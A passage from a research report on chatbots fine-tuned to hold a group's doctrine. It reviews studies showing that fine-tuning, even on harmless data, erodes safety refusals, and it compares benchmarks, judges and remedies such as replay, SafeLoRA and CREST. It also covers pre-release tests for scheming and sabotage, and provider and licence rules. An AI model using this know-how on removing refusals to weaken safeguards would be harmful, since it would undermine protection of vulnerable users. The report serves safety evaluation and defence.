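Cause is just as hard to establish. Suppose one person in 10,000 develops a delusion in a given year for reasons unrelated to AI. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so over 100,000 of them would develop one that year, and many would discuss it with the chatbot. Some of those transcripts would look exactly as if the chatbot had caused the delusion. The chatbot may have made an existing illness much worse in a few of these cases and made no difference in others. Someone who is becoming ill may also start using a chatbot more, which would make heavy use a symptom rather than a cause.

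Brooks is also an imperfect guide to doctrine models because the people around him did not share his theory. Psychiatrists generally don't diagnose a delusion when a person's religious or cultural community holds the same belief. A group's doctrine model might make its members more certain and more isolated without causing anything a doctor would recognise as an illness, so counts of clinical cases would miss most of the effect.

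### How owners differ from participants

In most of these experiments, researchers assigned people a chatbot for one short session and created its slant with a prompt, whereas owners of doctrine models choose them, usually believe the doctrine already and may use them for months. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, fine-tuning had removed a model's refusals without teaching it a doctrine, and the model was about as persuasive as the standard one with the same instructions. The way a builder creates a slant may not matter much in a short conversation. It probably matters more when a user argues back, since Slocum and colleagues' prompted models gave up planted claims more easily than their fine-tuned ones.

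The experiments could understate the effect on owners. Even in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, participants chose from 16 personal topics, so no single belief got 12 rounds of support. Owners may return to the same belief every evening. They also chose their models because they trust them, while participants had no particular reason to trust theirs.

The experiments could also overstate the effect. Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure, with an average belief of 55 out of 100, so their beliefs had room to move. An owner who is already 95% sure can gain only five points. For him, the harm may come when his model helps him dismiss good evidence against his belief. An experiment that measures only people's confidence could miss this.

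### Testing the question directly

A fairly cheap experiment could test whether people treat their own model's agreement as evidence. Researchers would ask several hundred people a question with a definite but little-known answer, such as whether crime in a certain city rose over the past decade. Each person would write a short essay defending an answer and rate their confidence in it. A language model would turn each essay into training examples, and the researchers would fine-tune a small model on them for a few dollars at most. Each participant would then ask their model the same question and rate their confidence again.

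Half of the participants would learn that the model had been trained on their essay. They should hardly change their confidence. If they became as confident as the uninformed half, knowing about the training would not have protected them. Another group could use a model trained on a stranger's essay that gave the same answer, to test whether people trust a model more because it is their own.

Measuring the effect of months of use would be harder. Researchers could recruit people who already hold a doctrine and want a chatbot that shares it, then randomly assign them to four groups. One group would get a model fine-tuned on the doctrine, another would get the same model with the doctrine in its system prompt instead, and a third would get the unmodified model. The fourth would wait six months for access. The study would then cover people who choose such a model, while chance would decide who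 gets it first.

The study would need to be fairly large. The standard formula for comparing two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The statistically significant effects in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment were mostly around 0.2, which would require 392 people per group. About 16% of their chatbot users failed to complete all the sessions in three weeks. If 40% dropped out over six months, the researchers would have to recruit about 650 people per group, or 2,600 in total.

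The most useful measurement would be how participants respond at the end, when all of them receive the same strong evidence against one part of the doctrine and for another. If the fine-tuned model makes people harder to correct, its users should respond less than the other groups to the unwelcome evidence, but just as much to the welcome evidence. Researchers could also record whom participants consulted during the six months and whether they cited the model's answers to other people.

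Ethics would limit which doctrines researchers could use. Giving people a chatbot that tells them to refuse cancer treatment would be indefensible, even if they had asked for such a chatbot. A disputed question in economics or history would be safer, but the results might not apply to beliefs that people build their lives around.

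## Whether safety training survives user fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that store a model's safety training, so a church that trains a chatbot on its sermons could also make it more likely to help someone commit a crime. In experiments with harmless training data, the effect ranges from no measurable change to the loss of most refusals. The result depends on the model, the training examples and, to a surprising degree, how researchers score the answers.

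### What a model could lose

Four properties need separate tests: refusing harmful requests, correcting dangerous errors, honesty and general ability. A model can lose one and keep the rest.

A fine-tuned model can keep refusing harmful requests while correcting fewer of its user's false beliefs. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained refused harmful requests as often as before but accepted more of their users' false beliefs. Suppose a member of a faith-healing group asks her chatbot how to tell her relatives that she has stopped taking insulin. A safe answer would tell her that stopping insulin could kill her, but a model that only refuses harmful requests would not object, because she hasn't asked for anything forbidden.

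General ability usually survives fine-tuning. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions or on questions about engineering, law or cybersecurity. The original model scored 68.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the new versions scored between 67.9% and 68.1%. Scores on honesty tests also changed little. Two versions trained on harmful answers lost much of their safety but dropped at most 1.5 points on MMLU.

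### How researchers score refusal

A typical test sends a model several hundred harmful requests and counts how many it fulfils. SORRY-Bench, a common choice, has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories that range from threats and fraud to unqualified medical advice. An LLM judge labels each answer as a refusal or a fulfilment. The judge was trained on 2,640 answers labelled by people, and its agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, is 81%.

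An answer can fulfil an unsafe request without being harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for insults for a mother-in-law who voted for Joe Biden. One model replied with a mild remark about the economy and another with a list of obscene abuse. The judge was checking whether the models fulfilled the request, so it counted both. Other judges, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, look for harmful content instead, so they can accept an answer that discusses a plan and explains its dangers rather than refusing.

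Chance also affects the scores, because a model picks its words partly at random. One of Fraser and colleagues' models rebuked a user who asked for racist abuse of Asian students, then wrote the abuse when it received the same request again. Training adds more randomness. The researchers trained five copies of a small Llama model on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that controls details such as the order of the examples. After four passes through the data, one copy fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests and another 82%. A builder who trained and tested only one copy could easily get a good score by chance and conclude that the model was safer than it was.

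### Measurements since 2023

Concern that harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training dates mainly from 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday questions and instructions, and both models gave more harmful answers afterwards. Wachter and colleagues report that Qi's team found refusals weakened most for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

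Fraser and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, using 14,624 examples from each collection, and harmful answers rose substantially in every case. They describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their download links lead to the base versions, which have had little or no safety training. If they used those versions, part of the rise may come from the models learning to answer questions at all.

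In the same study, GPT-4o-mini became safer on average after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, probably because of OpenAI's own checks. But some of the answers it did give were more toxic than before, including a threat to kill someone for voting.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking recent figures. The researchers safety-trained the base version of Llama 2 7B themselves, using 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it on one of three tasks and measured how often it gave harmful answers, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. The rate was 66.0% after training on school mathematics, 46.4% after computer code and 6.2% after film reviews.

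*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports much milder results for models that already had their developers' safety training. The researchers sent each model 1,840 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, using the fine-tuned version that had learned its task best. The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful.

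| Model | Before | After mathematics | After science with reasoning | After yes/no questions | After multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 17.1% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 35.8% |

The two large increases in the last column are mostly errors by the judge, Llama Guard. Training on multiple-choice questions taught the Qwen models to reply with a single letter, even when someone asked for help with a crime, and Llama Guard classed many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The other increases are all under eight points, and Qwen 3 4B became much safer after three of the four tasks.

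After training on the same mathematics collection, Alssum and colleagues' Llama 2 answered 66% of harmful requests and Vishnubhotla and colleagues' Llama 3.1 answered 7%, as scored by the same judge. The two studies used different requests and training settings, but the models' safety training also differed. The 10,000 examples used for Llama 2 may have made it less resistant to fine-tuning than Meta's own safety training made Llama 3.1. A builder who starts from a well-trained chat model should probably expect a result nearer the lower figure, though not with confidence, because *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on this collection substantially weakened the safety of the same Llama 3.1 8B.

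Pandey and colleagues also found small changes, except after training on harmful data. They tested models with harmful requests that a program had reworded to get past refusals. The original Llama 3.1 8B complied 18.8% of the time. The rate was 20.4% after training on general instructions, 20.0% after engineering data, and 21.7% after law or cybersecurity data, but 42.5% and 61.7% after the two harmful collections. The percentages imply a test of only 80 requests, each tried with three kinds of rewording, so the rise from 18.8% to 21.7% amounts to seven more successful attacks in 240 attempts. That rise could be due to chance, but the increases after training on harmful data are too large for that.

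Whether fine-tuning seems to make a model safer or less safe can depend on the test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that after mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful requests. When they trained the smallest Llama on Alpaca, further passes through the data made it fulfil more requests but give fewer harmful answers. A claim that a fine-tuned model "kept its safety" therefore means little unless the builder says which test and which judge support it.

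### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

One explanation is that the model forgets its safety training. When a model learns a new task, training changes weights that an earlier task relied on, and nothing in the new examples rewards the model for keeping the earlier skill. A model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, for example, gets no practice at refusing requests.

Fraser and colleagues had a Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on its own answers. Harmful answers rose much less than after training on the original answers, and one pass through the model's own Dolly answers reduced them. This suggests that the damage comes from unfamiliar content or style rather than the training process itself. They also cite earlier work in which harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical notation weakened safety the most. A builder might therefore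 preserve more safety by having the original model rewrite the group's texts in its own style before training on them, although nobody seems to have tried this with a doctrine.

Forgetting can't easily explain why more fine-tuning sometimes improves safety. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, safety usually worsened during the first one or two passes through the data and improved in later ones. Fraser and colleagues saw no such recovery, and the cause of the difference is unknown.

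A second explanation starts from a finding by another team, also led by Qi, that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. An answer that opens with "I can't help with that" will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "Here are" as a list of instructions. If safety training mostly makes refusal openings more likely, the model keeps its ability to write the instructions. If a builder then trains it on 5,300 helpful answers, none of which opens with a refusal, each answer makes a helpful opening slightly more likely, whatever its subject. This would explain how a few thousand harmless answers could undo a much larger programme of safety training.

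Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, looked for the cause in the model's weights. They further trained one copy of a model to be safer and another to be less safe, then compared each copy's weights with the original's to find a safe and an unsafe direction of movement. Next, they fine-tuned the original on 5,000 ordinary examples from Dolly or Alpaca and tracked how its weights moved. In all three models tested, the weights moved steadily in the unsafe direction. They hardly moved along the safe direction, though in some cases they moved slightly backward along it.

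Qwen 3 8B lost most of its safety after most of the change in its weights had already happened. On a scale where higher is safer, it started at about 5 and was still at 4 at that point, then fell below 1 as the weights changed more slowly. Wang and colleagues compare this to leaving a "safe basin", a region within which small changes to the weights do little harm. Training on more data also lowered safety further. The model finished at 3.8 after training on 3,000 Alpaca examples and at −0.3 after 50,000.

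The movement probably contributes to the damage and isn't just a side effect of training. When Wang and colleagues pushed the original weights in the unsafe direction without fine-tuning, the model became less safe the further they pushed. The three explanations are also compatible. Helpful openings could push the weights in the unsafe direction, and a drift away from refusals would look like forgetting to an outside observer.

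### Remedies during training

The simplest remedy is to add refusals to the training data. Alssum and colleagues added one safety example for every 20 ordinary ones. For a dataset of 5,300 pairs, that means 265 extra examples, which would add about nine cents to the cost of the Qwen3-8B run described earlier.

They also borrowed methods from continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new tasks without erasing old ones. The most reliable was dark experience replay. Before fine-tuning, the builder saves some harmful requests along with the scores that the safe model gives to every possible next word in its refusals. Training then minimises

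loss = loss on the new examples + λ × average (current score − saved score)²

where λ sets how strongly the second term counts. The model has to learn the new task while still scoring words in the refusals much as it did before. With ordinary refusals the model sees only which word to write next, but the saved scores also record how likely the safe model thought all the alternatives were.

With harmless data, this method cut the share of harmful answers after mathematics training from 66.0% to 0.5%, while the share of mathematics problems solved fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. In a harder test, the researchers replaced 10% of the mathematics examples with harmful answers. The table shows the results, including how often the model refused harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

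| Method | Harmful requests answered | Mathematics problems solved | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 5.8% | 21.4% | Not reported |
| Dark experience replay | 2.3% | 20.8% | 14.4% |
| Lisa, which also trains on safety examples | 1.8% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 3.0% |
| SafeLoRA | 24.4% | 23.0% | Not reported |

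Mixing in safety examples recovered most of the lost safety, lowered the math score by one point, and needs no special software. Replay recovered a little more but made the model refuse about one in seven harmless questions. A Bible chatbot trained this way might refuse to explain how Judas died because the answer involves suicide.

Learning without forgetting seems to offer the best balance. It keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to the original model's, without using any safety examples. However, its reported rates of harmful answers are identical for harmless and contaminated data on all three tasks, so they may contain an error. When harmful answers made up 20% of the data, the model trained with this method answered 55.6% of harmful requests, compared with 3.5% under replay.

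SafeLoRA adjusts the add-on after it has been trained. It compares the model's weights before and after the developer's safety training to find what that training changed, then modifies the parts of the add-on that fit poorly with those changes. It needs no safety examples, but its results are inconsistent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used it on Llama 3.1 8B after mathematics training to cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% with almost no loss of accuracy. Their safest version cut harmful answers to 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.7%. On Qwen 3 8B trained on science questions, SafeLoRA lowered accuracy and increased harmful answers.

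*RefusalGuard* is designed to protect the internal patterns that produce refusals while the rest of the model learns. When its developers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on mathematics, it preserved much more safety than ordinary LoRA, and the models still did well on the task.

### Choosing safer examples

Instead of changing the training method, a builder could remove the riskiest examples. Wang and colleagues gave each example a score based on how it would move the weights if the model trained on it alone:

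risk = Σ (match with the unsafe direction − match with the safe direction)

The sum covers every matrix with a LoRA add-on. To check the scores, the researchers ranked the examples in Dolly, took five groups of 1,000 from different points in the ranking and trained a separate copy of Qwen 3 8B on each. The copy trained on the riskiest group answered 71% of harmful requests. The others answered 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%, in descending order of risk.

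These examples all looked harmless, so a filter that looks for offensive text would have let them through. The ranking also carried over to larger models. Using scores computed with Qwen 3 8B to group the examples, the 32-billion-weight version answered 29% of harmful requests after training on the riskiest group and 2% after training on the safest.

The range from 3% to 71% may help explain why other experiments disagree so much, since two teams that draw different samples from the same collection could get very different results. It also suggests that filtering could help, but a builder would first have to train the safe and unsafe copies or find someone else's. If the riskiest texts in a group's archive were also the clearest statements of its doctrine, filtering would remove the texts the builder most wants the model to learn from.

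### Correction while the model runs

A builder can also correct answers as the model writes them, without changing its weights. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) describes a system called CREST, which takes its safety guidance from a second, general-purpose model. CREST lets the specialised model write a few words, then checks whether its internal activity resembles that of a model giving unsafe answers. If so, CREST pushes the activity in a safer direction for the next 50 tokens, then stops. This design fits the idea that the opening of an answer largely determines the rest.

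Gan and colleagues tried CREST on three models that other developers had specialised for coding, mathematics and medicine. The coding model's share of insecure programs fell from 18% to 14%, and the mathematics model's rate of safe responses rose from 92% to 96%. The medical model already refused 99% of unsafe medical requests and stayed at 99%. The largest advertised gain, 22.2%, is the coding model's drop of four percentage points as a share of the original 18%. With CREST, answers took 1.3 times as long, and the models' abilities hardly changed.

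Other methods let the second model influence the choice of words directly. When Qwen 3 8B guided the mathematics model this way, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. The mathematics model often reached the right answer, but the guide made it keep writing, and the marking program then picked up a later number. A doctrine model might have a similar problem, because a general-purpose guide writes differently from the group's own texts.

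This kind of correction is useful to an operator who runs a chatbot for others and wants to keep it safe. It offers little protection when people download the model, because whoever runs it can leave the correction out.

### Inkling and filtering before training

The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on users to apply any of these remedies. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concludes that refusal behaviour "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard for an open-weight release". Before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company therefore asked how dangerous the models would be without their refusals.

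Thinking Machines tested both models in three ways. Its staff checked the models' knowledge of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, tested for more ordinary misuse, and tried harmful requests in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then ran their own tests: Scale AI on general misuse, FAR.AI on weapons and hacking, Apollo Research on scheming and sabotage, and Handshake AI on conversations about suicide, eating disorders and other dangers to vulnerable users. Finally, Thinking Machines made versions of both models that complied with harmful requests, then repeated the weapons and hacking tests on them. These versions were no more capable at those tasks than existing open-weight models.

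That result supports the decision to release Inkling, but it is a comparison with models people can already download, so it doesn't show that Inkling is safe in absolute terms. It also provides little reassurance about doctrine models, because Handshake AI tested the original models, and a builder's version might respond very differently to a suicidal user. A doctrine model could also cause harm without any rare knowledge, for example by telling someone to stop taking insulin.

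A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) removed documents about dangerous subjects from the pretraining data. According to Thinking Machines, this kind of filtering lowers scores on tests of weapons knowledge and leaves unrelated abilities intact. Fine-tuning can't restore knowledge the model never had, although a builder could try to teach it the missing material. Thinking Machines regards how well filtering works as an open question, because a capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge and because dangerous and ordinary science overlap.

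Filtering training data protects best against specialised recipes, which appear in relatively few documents. It would not work well against false medical doctrines. Anti-vaccine arguments, for example, are all over the web, and a model that had never seen them would be worse at explaining why they are wrong.

### From mathematics problems to doctrines

Nobody seems to have published a test of how a model responds to harmful requests before and after it is fine-tuned to hold a religious, political or medical doctrine. The closest evidence is Wachter and colleagues' test of how often models avoid political questions. GPT-3.5 avoided them 92.55% of the time before fine-tuning, 0.42% after training on liberal views and 1.66% after training on conservative ones. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rate was 55.02% before fine-tuning, 3.54% after liberal training and 12.56% after conservative training.

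So fine-tuning can almost completely remove a trained habit of holding back when the training examples teach the model to answer that kind of question. The figures don't show that other refusals disappear too, and declining to discuss gun control is very different from declining to help with a murder.

A typical doctrine dataset consists of a few thousand questions with prose answers, so its form is closer to Dolly and Alpaca than to a mathematics collection. The results from those two collections should therefore carry over best, and they include some of the worst losses of safety. Wang and colleagues also used about as many examples (5,000) as Rozado (5,282), but they made ten passes through the data, more than a hobbyist normally would.

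Fine-tuning could strengthen or weaken a model's refusals, depending on the doctrine. Sermons against violence and fraud might strengthen some refusals, while texts that teach contempt for a movement's enemies might weaken refusals to write threats or abuse. Medical doctrines are the most worrying, because their training examples may themselves contain advice that safety training teaches a model not to give. Such a dataset would resemble the contaminated ones in Alssum and colleagues' experiments. Llama 2 answered 6.2% of harmful requests after training on film reviews alone, but 78.3% when a tenth of the examples were harmful. Those examples covered many kinds of harm, however, and a dataset that was wrong only about vaccines might do narrower damage. Emergent misalignment shows that training on narrow bad advice can sometimes make a model misbehave in other areas, but not how often that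 would happen here.

Refusal scores can also make a model trained to endorse its owner's beliefs look more dangerous than it is. SORRY-Bench counts promoting a political belief as unsafe, and ten of its 440 requests are of this kind. A campaign's chatbot that complied with all ten could raise its measured rate of unsafe responses by up to 2.3 percentage points without being any more likely to help with crimes.

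A low score can also mislead, by making a model look safer than it is. A faith-healing chatbot could refuse every request for a weapon or a phishing email, pass the benchmark and still tell a diabetic to trust in prayer. Graham and colleagues found that training on food pseudoscience reduced pushback against delusions, and that drop is a better indicator of this danger than any refusal score.

A careful builder would therefore test both the original model and the new one on harmful requests and on messages from people who are about to make a dangerous mistake, running each prompt several times. Small differences could easily be due to chance, such as a rise from 10% to 12% on 440 requests.

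If the new model does worse, the obvious first remedy is to add a few hundred safety examples. The examples in these studies mostly taught refusal, so the builder would also need to write corrections, such as replies that urge a user to keep taking insulin. These corrections shouldn't conflict with what most churches and political groups believe. But a group that teaches that insulin is unnecessary can't add those replies without contradicting its own doctrine, and methods that suppress harmful examples would tend to suppress that part of the doctrine too.

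## What providers, licences and laws allow

Someone else's rules may still constrain a group that won't add corrections to its own training data. A doctrine model usually goes through five stages, and who controls each one depends mostly on whether the builder uses hosted fine-tuning or downloads the weights.

| Stage | Hosted fine-tuning | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data upload | The provider can scan files and reject them | Nobody else sees the data |
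| Training | The provider can refuse or stop the job | The builder |
| Hosting | The provider can switch the model off | The builder, or a company that rents out servers |
| Sharing | The provider, unless customers can download their weights | A site such as Hugging Face, but only for the copies it hosts |
| Use | The provider can monitor customers and close accounts | Courts and regulators, if they find out |

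### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI used to be one of the easiest places to train a doctrine model. Rozado made RightWingGPT there, and Graham and colleagues made their economics models there. OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

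Customers can keep using the models they have already trained until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027. Someone who trains a copy of GPT-4.1 on January 5 will be able to use it for nine days, unless OpenAI agrees to sell them dedicated capacity. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six. Graham and colleagues' models will become unavailable on the same day, so anyone who wants to check their results will have to train a different model.

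OpenAI told customers by email that it was ending self-serve fine-tuning because newer models follow instructions much better and "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer people need fine-tuning (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). The passages Sawers quotes don't mention misuse. A customer who posted the news on OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, suspected that the company wanted to save money.

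OpenAI's reasoning makes sense for a business that wants invoices in a particular format, but less sense for doctrine models, because the prompted models that Slocum and colleagues tested often gave up a planted claim when someone argued with them. A builder who wants a firmer commitment will probably move to another hosted service or to an open-weight model. The wind-down could therefore push some builders from a company that checked their models to home computers, where nobody checks them.

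Downloaded weights keep working after a provider withdraws the model. Mistral could stop offering Nemo without affecting the phones that run Enoch, and a copy could still work in 20 years if someone keeps suitable hardware and software.

### Which companies still offer fine-tuning

Google Cloud offers three kinds of tuning for its Gemini models, including supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. It recommends hundreds to thousands of answer pairs for preference tuning. A dataset like the right-leaning one from Agiza and colleagues would fall within that range.

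By May 2026, businesses could no longer start fine-tuning Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, although Sawers wrote that month that they still could. The only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, in one American region. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Amazon classed that model as "legacy" there on March 10, 2026, which ended new tuning jobs, and shut it down on September 10. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* had promoted the option as a way to add specialised business knowledge.

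Amazon has also retired some of the Llama models on the same list and classed the others as legacy, so the only text models on it still open to new fine-tuning jobs are Amazon's own Nova models. A group can't use this service to train a current Claude model on its creed, though it can still put the creed in a prompt.

Thinking Machines still lets customers train a wide range of models on Tinker. Unlike Google's and Amazon's terms, Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow customers to download the weights of certain open models, along with any changes they have made. After that, the company can't stop the model by closing the account. If the company ends the agreement because the customer broke the rules, it doesn't have to provide the usual 30 days to retrieve files, so a customer who expects this has a reason to download early.

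### What providers check

According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests every finished model in 13 categories, such as hate, violence and instructions for self-harm, and blocks the model from deployment if too many of its answers in a category fail. One category is "propaganda", which OpenAI defines as "praise or assistance for ideology that violates our policies". The definition doesn't name any ideologies, but a model that praised mainstream conservatism or Catholicism would presumably pass, while one that praised a terrorist movement presumably would not.

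OpenAI also screens training files. When it opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in 2023, it said it ran customers' data through its moderation tool and a GPT-4-based check. In August 2025 one customer complained that the fine-tuning service had rejected a file that passed the public moderation tool, so the internal check may be stricter.

These checks look for dangerous or abusive content, but data that teaches a doctrine may contain neither. The economics and music answers that shifted GPT-4.1's politics are an example. A filter would have trouble catching such data without also rejecting ordinary textbooks and record reviews.

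Microsoft takes a similar approach on its Azure cloud service. It scans training data automatically. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails at no charge, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories it found, such as hate, self-harm or violence. It also checks the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

Providers differ in how closely they monitor what customers do later. If Google Cloud's automated classifiers flag suspicious activity, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 30 days to look for violations, although customers can ask to opt out. For its consumer products, Google combines automated systems with human review. People who repeatedly break the rules can lose access, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* explains how they can appeal. AWS's *Responsible use*, by contrast, states that Bedrock doesn't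 store or review customers' prompts or the model's answers. A church running a chatbot on Bedrock would probably welcome that privacy, but it makes Amazon less likely to notice if the chatbot starts giving dangerous medical advice.

Thinking Machines reserves the right to monitor customers' use and data, by hand or automatically, but doesn't commit to doing so. It promises not to train its own models on customers' data. Its terms don't describe a test that every finished model must pass.

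### What providers forbid

None of the rules compared here prohibits training a model on lawful religious, political or medical beliefs as such, but they do forbid certain kinds of content that those beliefs can include.

| Provider and product | False health claims | Hate | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), for downloaded weights | Bars false claims likely to cause public harm | Bars content that promotes hatred or discrimination | Bars harmful false claims about elections |
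| Thinking Machines Lab, for Tinker | Bars "false" or "deceptive" uses | Bars promoting hatred | No specific rule |
| Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) | Bars misleading claims about harmful practices, if meant to deceive | Bars hate speech | Bars misleading claims about democratic processes, if meant to deceive |
| AWS (2025), for its AI services | Bars "intentional disinformation" | Bars harassing or harming groups | No specific rule |
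| OpenAI, for fine-tuned models | Tests for advice that violates its policies | Tests for hate | Tests for "propaganda" |

The biggest difference is that some rules cover only intentional deception. Google forbids misleading health claims made "in order to deceive", and Amazon forbids "intentional disinformation or deception". Read literally, neither rule covers a man who sincerely believes that vaccines cause autism and trains a chatbot to tell people so, even if it misleads many of them. This is a serious gap for doctrine models, since most of their builders are probably sincere.

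Thinking Machines' policy for downloaded weights has no such gap. The company prohibits "demonstrably false information likely to cause public harm", whether or not the builder believes it. Its examples include false claims about public health, elections and scientific consensus. If Adams built his next model on Inkling, an answer telling people to avoid measles vaccines would almost certainly break this rule, and his climate answer probably would too.

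The rule is less clear for a church that teaches that God created the Earth 6,000 years ago. The claim contradicts a scientific consensus, but the company would also have to show that the claim was likely to cause public harm. A ban on promoting "discrimination" is similarly unclear for the many churches that ordain only men, because their chatbots would defend that practice. Thinking Machines probably didn't have these churches in mind, but whoever enforces its rules would have to decide whether they apply.

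Thinking Machines has even more discretion over how Tinker is used. It can act against any use it considers "objectionable" and end the agreement for any reason with written notice, so it could refuse even a lawful creed. The terms also prohibit uploading legally protected categories of sensitive information, which under European privacy law include data that reveals an identifiable person's religious beliefs or political opinions. A church could probably upload its sermons, but uploading members' prayer requests might break this rule.

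Some providers set extra limits that affect medical doctrines. Amazon requires customers who use AI for consequential decisions, such as medical advice, to assess the risks and arrange human oversight. Thinking Machines bars people from using its downloadable models for unlicensed medical advice or for activities that risk death or bodily harm. A faith-healing group whose chatbot told a diabetic to stop taking insulin would break both bans, even if no clause mentioned faith healing.

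Amazon also says it builds the first generation of Nova to moderate content including misinformation that endangers health, blames people for deliberate deception or undermines "an institution with general public credibility". The last category could include much of what Adams publishes about government agencies and drug companies. But Amazon applies this guideline to its own training, not to customers, and fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained habits.

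### How Inkling's licence fits with its use policy

Inkling comes with two sets of terms that aren't fully consistent. One is the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that irrevocably lets people alter and redistribute the model. Its conditions are mostly about keeping notices and marking changes, and it doesn't limit what people use the model for.

Thinking Machines Lab also publishes the use policy that bars false health claims. According to the policy, anyone who downloads or uses the weights, or uses a modified version, agrees to follow it. The company can change the policy at any time, and continued use counts as acceptance. The policy includes a rule for which terms apply if it conflicts with Tinker's, but no reference to the Apache licence.

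The most natural way to reconcile them is to treat the licence as covering copyright and patents, and the policy as a separate contract about conduct. On this reading, someone who trained Inkling to oppose vaccines would keep the right to copy the weights but would have breached the contract with Thinking Machines. The company could sue or, more simply, close the person's Tinker account.

The builder has a fairly good argument that if the licence doesn't restrict the model's purpose, the company can't add such restrictions in another document. His case would be stronger if he had received the weights from a third party under the Apache licence alone and had never seen the policy, because American courts usually want evidence that people had notice of an online contract before enforcing it. No court seems to have ruled on this combination of licence and policy for a language model.

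Meta wrote Llama's use policy into the licence itself, so someone who breaks the policy also breaks the licence, and Meta can then end their permission to use the model. Many open-source developers don't regard Llama as open source for this reason, because their usual definition rules out limits on what it can be used for.

The difference mostly affects builders with something to lose, such as a charity whose legal department will read both documents and avoid the risk. An anonymous builder on 4chan is unlikely to read either, and Thinking Machines would have to identify him before it could sue. The company acknowledges in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that releasing weights is irreversible.

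### Mistral and Hugging Face

Adams's nonprofit didn't need anyone's approval to build its published model. Mistral released Nemo under the Apache 2.0 licence, so the nonprofit could change it, rename it and give it away. Mistral's separate rules for the services it hosts prohibit hateful content, among other things, but they give it no practical way to stop a model that runs on someone else's phone.

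Builders most often publish open-weight models on Hugging Face. Its content rules mainly target illegal and abusive material, including hate speech and harassment. The site can add a warning to a model, require people to request access to it, or disable it.

Hugging Face appears to act against models that produce abuse but tolerate ones that promote a disputed medical doctrine, judging by two cases from earlier in this report. It eventually blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, and the notice on the model's page lists misuses such as hate speech, spam and defamation but doesn't condemn any political position. In April 2026, the company was still hosting the model from Adams's nonprofit. Two cases can't establish a general policy, though, and perhaps nobody had complained about the Adams model.

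A site's block on a model also applies only to that site, since anyone with a copy can share it directly or upload it elsewhere. The block still reduces the number of casual users, which may be its main benefit.

### When someone who alters a model becomes its provider

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that trained it. Under a rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

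A common estimate of the computing used for training, in arithmetic operations, is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

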